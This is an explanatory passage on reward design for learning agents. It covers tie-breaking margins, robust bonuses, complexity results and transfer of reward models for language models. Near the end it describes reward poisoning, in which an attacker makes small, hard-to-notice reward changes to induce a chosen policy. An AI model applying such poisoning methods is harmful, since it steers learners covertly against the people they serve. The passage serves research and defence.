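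A designer who knows the learner well can still choose a reward that barely works. Suppose a learner gains 1 from an unwanted action and 0 from the wanted one, and the designer offers a bonus for the wanted action. The learner prefers the wanted action only if the bonus is above 1, and at exactly 1 the two actions are equally good.

A bonus of exactly 1 leaves the learner indifferent between the two actions. In the optimistic version of the bilevel problem, the learner then takes the wanted action, so 1 is the smallest sufficient bonus. In the pessimistic version, it takes the unwanted action, so there is no smallest sufficient bonus, because any bonus above 1 works, however close to 1 it is. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, use an equivalent example to explain why they look for incentives that are only close to the minimum.

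If the unwanted action is really worth 1.01, a bonus of 1 fails completely. Even if it is worth exactly 1, so that the two actions tie, a learner that sometimes makes mistakes is unreliable. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the learner takes the wanted action 50% of the time when the designer offers a bonus of 1, 73% at 1.1 and 95% at 1.3.

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a principal who pays an agent with different interests, such as a navigation app that offers its users coupons. One of their examples has three paths, which could be routes through a city:

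| Route | Worth to the driver | Worth to the app |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

With a budget of 1, the app can make route B as attractive as route A, but not more attractive. The app gets 3.5 if the driver breaks the tie in its favour and 2 otherwise. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume the favourable case and acknowledge that this limits the result. They also point out that two almost identical sets of bonuses can produce very different outcomes, so the usual tools for bilevel problems don't help.

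### Paying for a safety margin

The obvious remedy is to pay a little more than necessary. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, start from an existing reward $\bar R$ and a list of forbidden actions, such as stepping towards a cliff edge. They look for a new reward $R$ that solves

$$\min_R\;\max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R)}\;\|\bar R-R\|_2-\lambda\,\rho(\pi,\bar R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R)\subseteq\Pi_{\text{adm}}$$

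Here $\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R)$ contains every deterministic policy whose score under $R$ is less than $\epsilon$ below the best, and $\Pi_{\text{adm}}$ contains the policies that avoid forbidden actions. The score $\rho$ measures performance under the original reward, and $\lambda$ weights it against the penalty for changing that reward. The solution guarantees that a learner avoids the forbidden actions however it breaks ties, even if its policy is slightly suboptimal.

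In the two-action example, the designer can also lower the reward for the unwanted action. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the smallest sufficient change lowers the unwanted action's reward from 1 to 0.45 and raises the wanted action's reward from 0 to 0.55. The Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards is 0.78, compared with 0.71 if the two rewards are only made equal.

The margin requires a much larger gap in states that the learner rarely visits. If actions don't affect what happens next, the required gap is $\epsilon$ divided by the share of discounted time that the learner spends in the state. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a state with a 1% share, the gap is 0.1/0.01 = 10. A smaller gap would let the learner choose the forbidden action there and still score within 0.1 of the best policy overall.

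Finding the safe reward with the lowest cost is hard in general because there can be exponentially many admissible policies to induce. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum cost is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee a cost within a factor of the minimum that approaches the square root of the number of state–action pairs. They therefore use a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for one with a lower cost to induce.

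Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study a designer who can only add rewards in certain states, within a budget. Their main example is a network defender who uses decoys to attract an attacker. They look for bonuses that keep the intended policy optimal under any change to them of total size up to a margin $c$. The defender then gets the best possible result however the attacker breaks ties, and even if the attacker misjudges the bonuses by a total of less than $c$.

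They also give a guarantee for attackers who make random mistakes, described by an entropy term of weight $\tau$:

$$\text{payoff}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{2\tau\log|\mathcal A|}{b(1-\gamma)}\Big)\times\text{best payoff}$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $b$ is the attacker's loss from switching to the best suboptimal deterministic policy. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.01$ and $b=1$, the defender gets at least 72% of the best payoff. If $b$ is 0.2 instead, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

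The defender in the experiments had a budget of 4. The standard method took any optimal set of bonuses, while the robust method maximised the margin.

| Environment | Best payoff | Standard bonuses, worst tie-breaking | Robust bonuses, worst tie-breaking | Total bonuses, standard and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | about 0.398 | 0.433 | 3.72 and 3.99 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 2.90 and 4.00 |
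| Computer network | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 1.22 and 4.00 |

In the network, the robust bonuses were more than three times as large, though a smaller margin would have required smaller bonuses. Wu and colleagues prove that a margin is possible exactly when the designer can achieve the best payoff without using the whole budget. In the two-action example, a budget of 1 leaves no margin, while a budget of 1.2 allows a margin of 0.2.

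A larger bonus doesn't help if the designer can't reward the right thing. If two routes to the desk are equally long and the designer can reward only arrival, the routes stay tied however large the bonus is. A margin also doesn't make a reward easy to learn from. Many of the 107 rewards in the food-and-water grid encoded the task properly, but some algorithms learned much better from them than others did.

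### Designing for an unknown learner

A designer who isn't sure what the learner wants can still choose one set of bonuses that works for several possible learners. The bonus for each wanted action just has to be slightly more than the most demanding learner would need. If three possible learners would lose 1, 2 and 5 by switching to the wanted action, a bonus of 5.1 works for all of them, but it's far more than the first one needs.

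Savas and colleagues study a designer who knows the possible types of learner but not which one is present, and who can adjust the incentives after seeing how the learner behaves. They prove that minimising the designer's worst-case cost is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any NP-complete problem. If the incentives are fixed in advance, the corresponding decision problem is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy if one type always needs the largest incentives, because the designer can plan for that type alone. These results hold even for learners that care only about their immediate reward.

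A limited budget makes the problem hard even when the designer knows the learner's reward exactly. Suppose the learner is equally likely to face any of three decisions, and the designer has a budget of 10. Changing the first decision uses 6 and gains 8, while changing either of the others uses 5 and gains 6. If the designer starts with the decision that gains the most per unit of budget, it changes the first, gains 8, and has too little left to change another. Changing the other two instead gains 12. With many decisions, this is the knapsack problem, which Ben-Porat and colleagues use to prove that reward shaping on a budget is NP-hard.

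Efficient approximations exist for two kinds of environment. If each state can be reached from only one other state, the algorithm needs only a slightly larger budget to match the best result possible under the original budget. If each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the task has a fixed length, the algorithm needs a slightly larger budget and may achieve slightly less utility than that best result.

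### Reusing reward models

Reward models for language models show similar problems. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test of reward-model accuracy, used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with PPO. Reward models from the same family as the policy, trained on similar prompts, produced similarly good policies even though their accuracy scores varied widely. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting model or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the most accurate reward models didn't improve the policy at all. The paper therefore recommends using a good reward model's training recipe to train a new one, instead of reusing the finished model.

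Reuse worked much better when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 replies. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.87. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) adapted a reward model to a Llama 3 policy, then used it to choose training data for a Mistral model, which scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than with the original reward model. Reward models may transfer better when they choose between finished replies than when a policy keeps searching for higher scores.

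The learner's starting point can determine whether a reward helps or hurts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that partial credit can slow training. Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time and a half-correct one 30% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the gradient for the half-correct answer is initially about 12 times as large, so training moves the model towards half-correct answers. Giving half-correct answers no reward avoids this, though it makes the reward less accurate. A model that starts with the two percentages reversed does not have this problem.

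Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, though in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. The result adds to the evidence from Razin and colleagues that the best reward model varies with the starting policy.

Some rewards are about the learner's own abilities. A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by estimating how likely the policy is to complete it correctly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits its error into two parts:

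$$r-q^{\pi_2}=(r-q^{\pi_1})+(q^{\pi_1}-q^{\pi_2})$$

Here $r$ is the predicted chance of success, $q^{\pi_1}$ is the true chance for the policy that generated the training data, and $q^{\pi_2}$ is the true chance for the policy that now uses the scores. Suppose the old policy would succeed 80% of the time and the new one 30%, and the model predicts 75%. The prediction is 5 points too low for the old policy but 45 points too high for the new one, and more data from the old policy can't fix the error for the new one.

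The learner also changes during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch between the replies used to train the reward model, which came from the starting policy, and those the current policy generates. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old replies that the current policy is more likely to generate. This improved results on summarization and chat without new human labels.

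Even the stopping time can change which reward model looks best. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

### When the learner is upgraded

A reward that makes up for a learner's weakness may stop helping once the weakness is gone. For example, the novelty bonus stopped helping the worm-eating bird when the bird could plan far enough ahead.

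Learned rewards can fail even when the new learner is no better than the old one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found rewards that worked for the policy trained alongside them but failed when used to train a new policy from scratch. The first policy may have learned from a sequence of changing rewards, while the new one gets only the final version. How badly relearning failed depended on the reward model's design and training data. The researchers recommend routinely testing learned rewards by training new policies on them.

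Some learned rewards do transfer. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, optimised rewards over many lifetimes of learning. These rewards also worked for other kinds of agents and when the environment's dynamics changed. One likely reason is that each reward had to guide learning throughout an agent's lifetime, so it couldn't rely on the agent already having a trained policy.

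### Can people still read the reward?

People often inspect a reward to find out what an AI system is supposed to do. That is harder when the reward also compensates for the learner's limitations. Someone who read the bird's reward, for example, would probably conclude that the designer wanted an explorer.

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) develops eight checks for common mistakes in a reward. It applies them to published research on self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly every reward. Such checks are valuable, but someone tailoring a reward to a particular learner may deliberately include something that looks like a mistake, so a reviewer also needs to know which learner the reward was for and why each term is there.

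Learned rewards are even harder to interpret. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward in simple grids and Atari games, then examined which parts of the image affected the output. Some models had learned surprising rules that happened to work in training. In a modified grid, one of these learned rewards would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving it a true return of zero.

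### Whose goals does the reward serve?

The mathematics of reward design works for any goal. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that a navigation app might want to send drivers past businesses that have paid for advertising. A better model of the drivers would help the app do this with smaller coupons, whether or not the detour benefits the drivers.

An attacker can use the same methods to make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. In this attack, called reward poisoning, the attacker keeps the change to the reward small enough to escape notice. In the two-action example, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.45 and 0.55 is a safety measure if the second action is safe and an attack if it is harmful. The margin between the rewards makes the change reliable in both cases.

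The attacker's problem can be easier than the well-meaning designer's. Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient approximate method for inducing one chosen policy, whereas finding the smallest reward change that induces any admissible policy is hard even to approximate. A well-meaning designer can also use the easier method by choosing one safe policy, though another might have required a smaller change.

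### Keeping the utility separate

Defenders of tailored rewards can reply that nobody needs to infer the goal from the reward. The designer can record the utility separately, treat the reward as a training setting, and test every new policy against the utility. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

This is a good answer when the designer can measure the utility and test the right situations. Counting meals would expose the agent that never stops drinking, if someone tests it with the food and water far apart. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing policies with measures other than the reward model that trained them, and keeping versioned records of everything that affects the reward, including prompts, scoring rules and thresholds.

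The training reward is a poor substitute for such tests. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a language model for research tasks, found that a model without preliminary training on examples earned a higher reward than one with it, but did worse on later evaluations. Reward was usually a good guide for comparing versions that started from the same model.

Separate testing is hardest for designers who have only comparisons, because they need people to judge each new policy's behaviour. Testing against the designer's utility also doesn't protect anyone else. For example, an app that sends drivers past its advertisers would pass its owner's tests.
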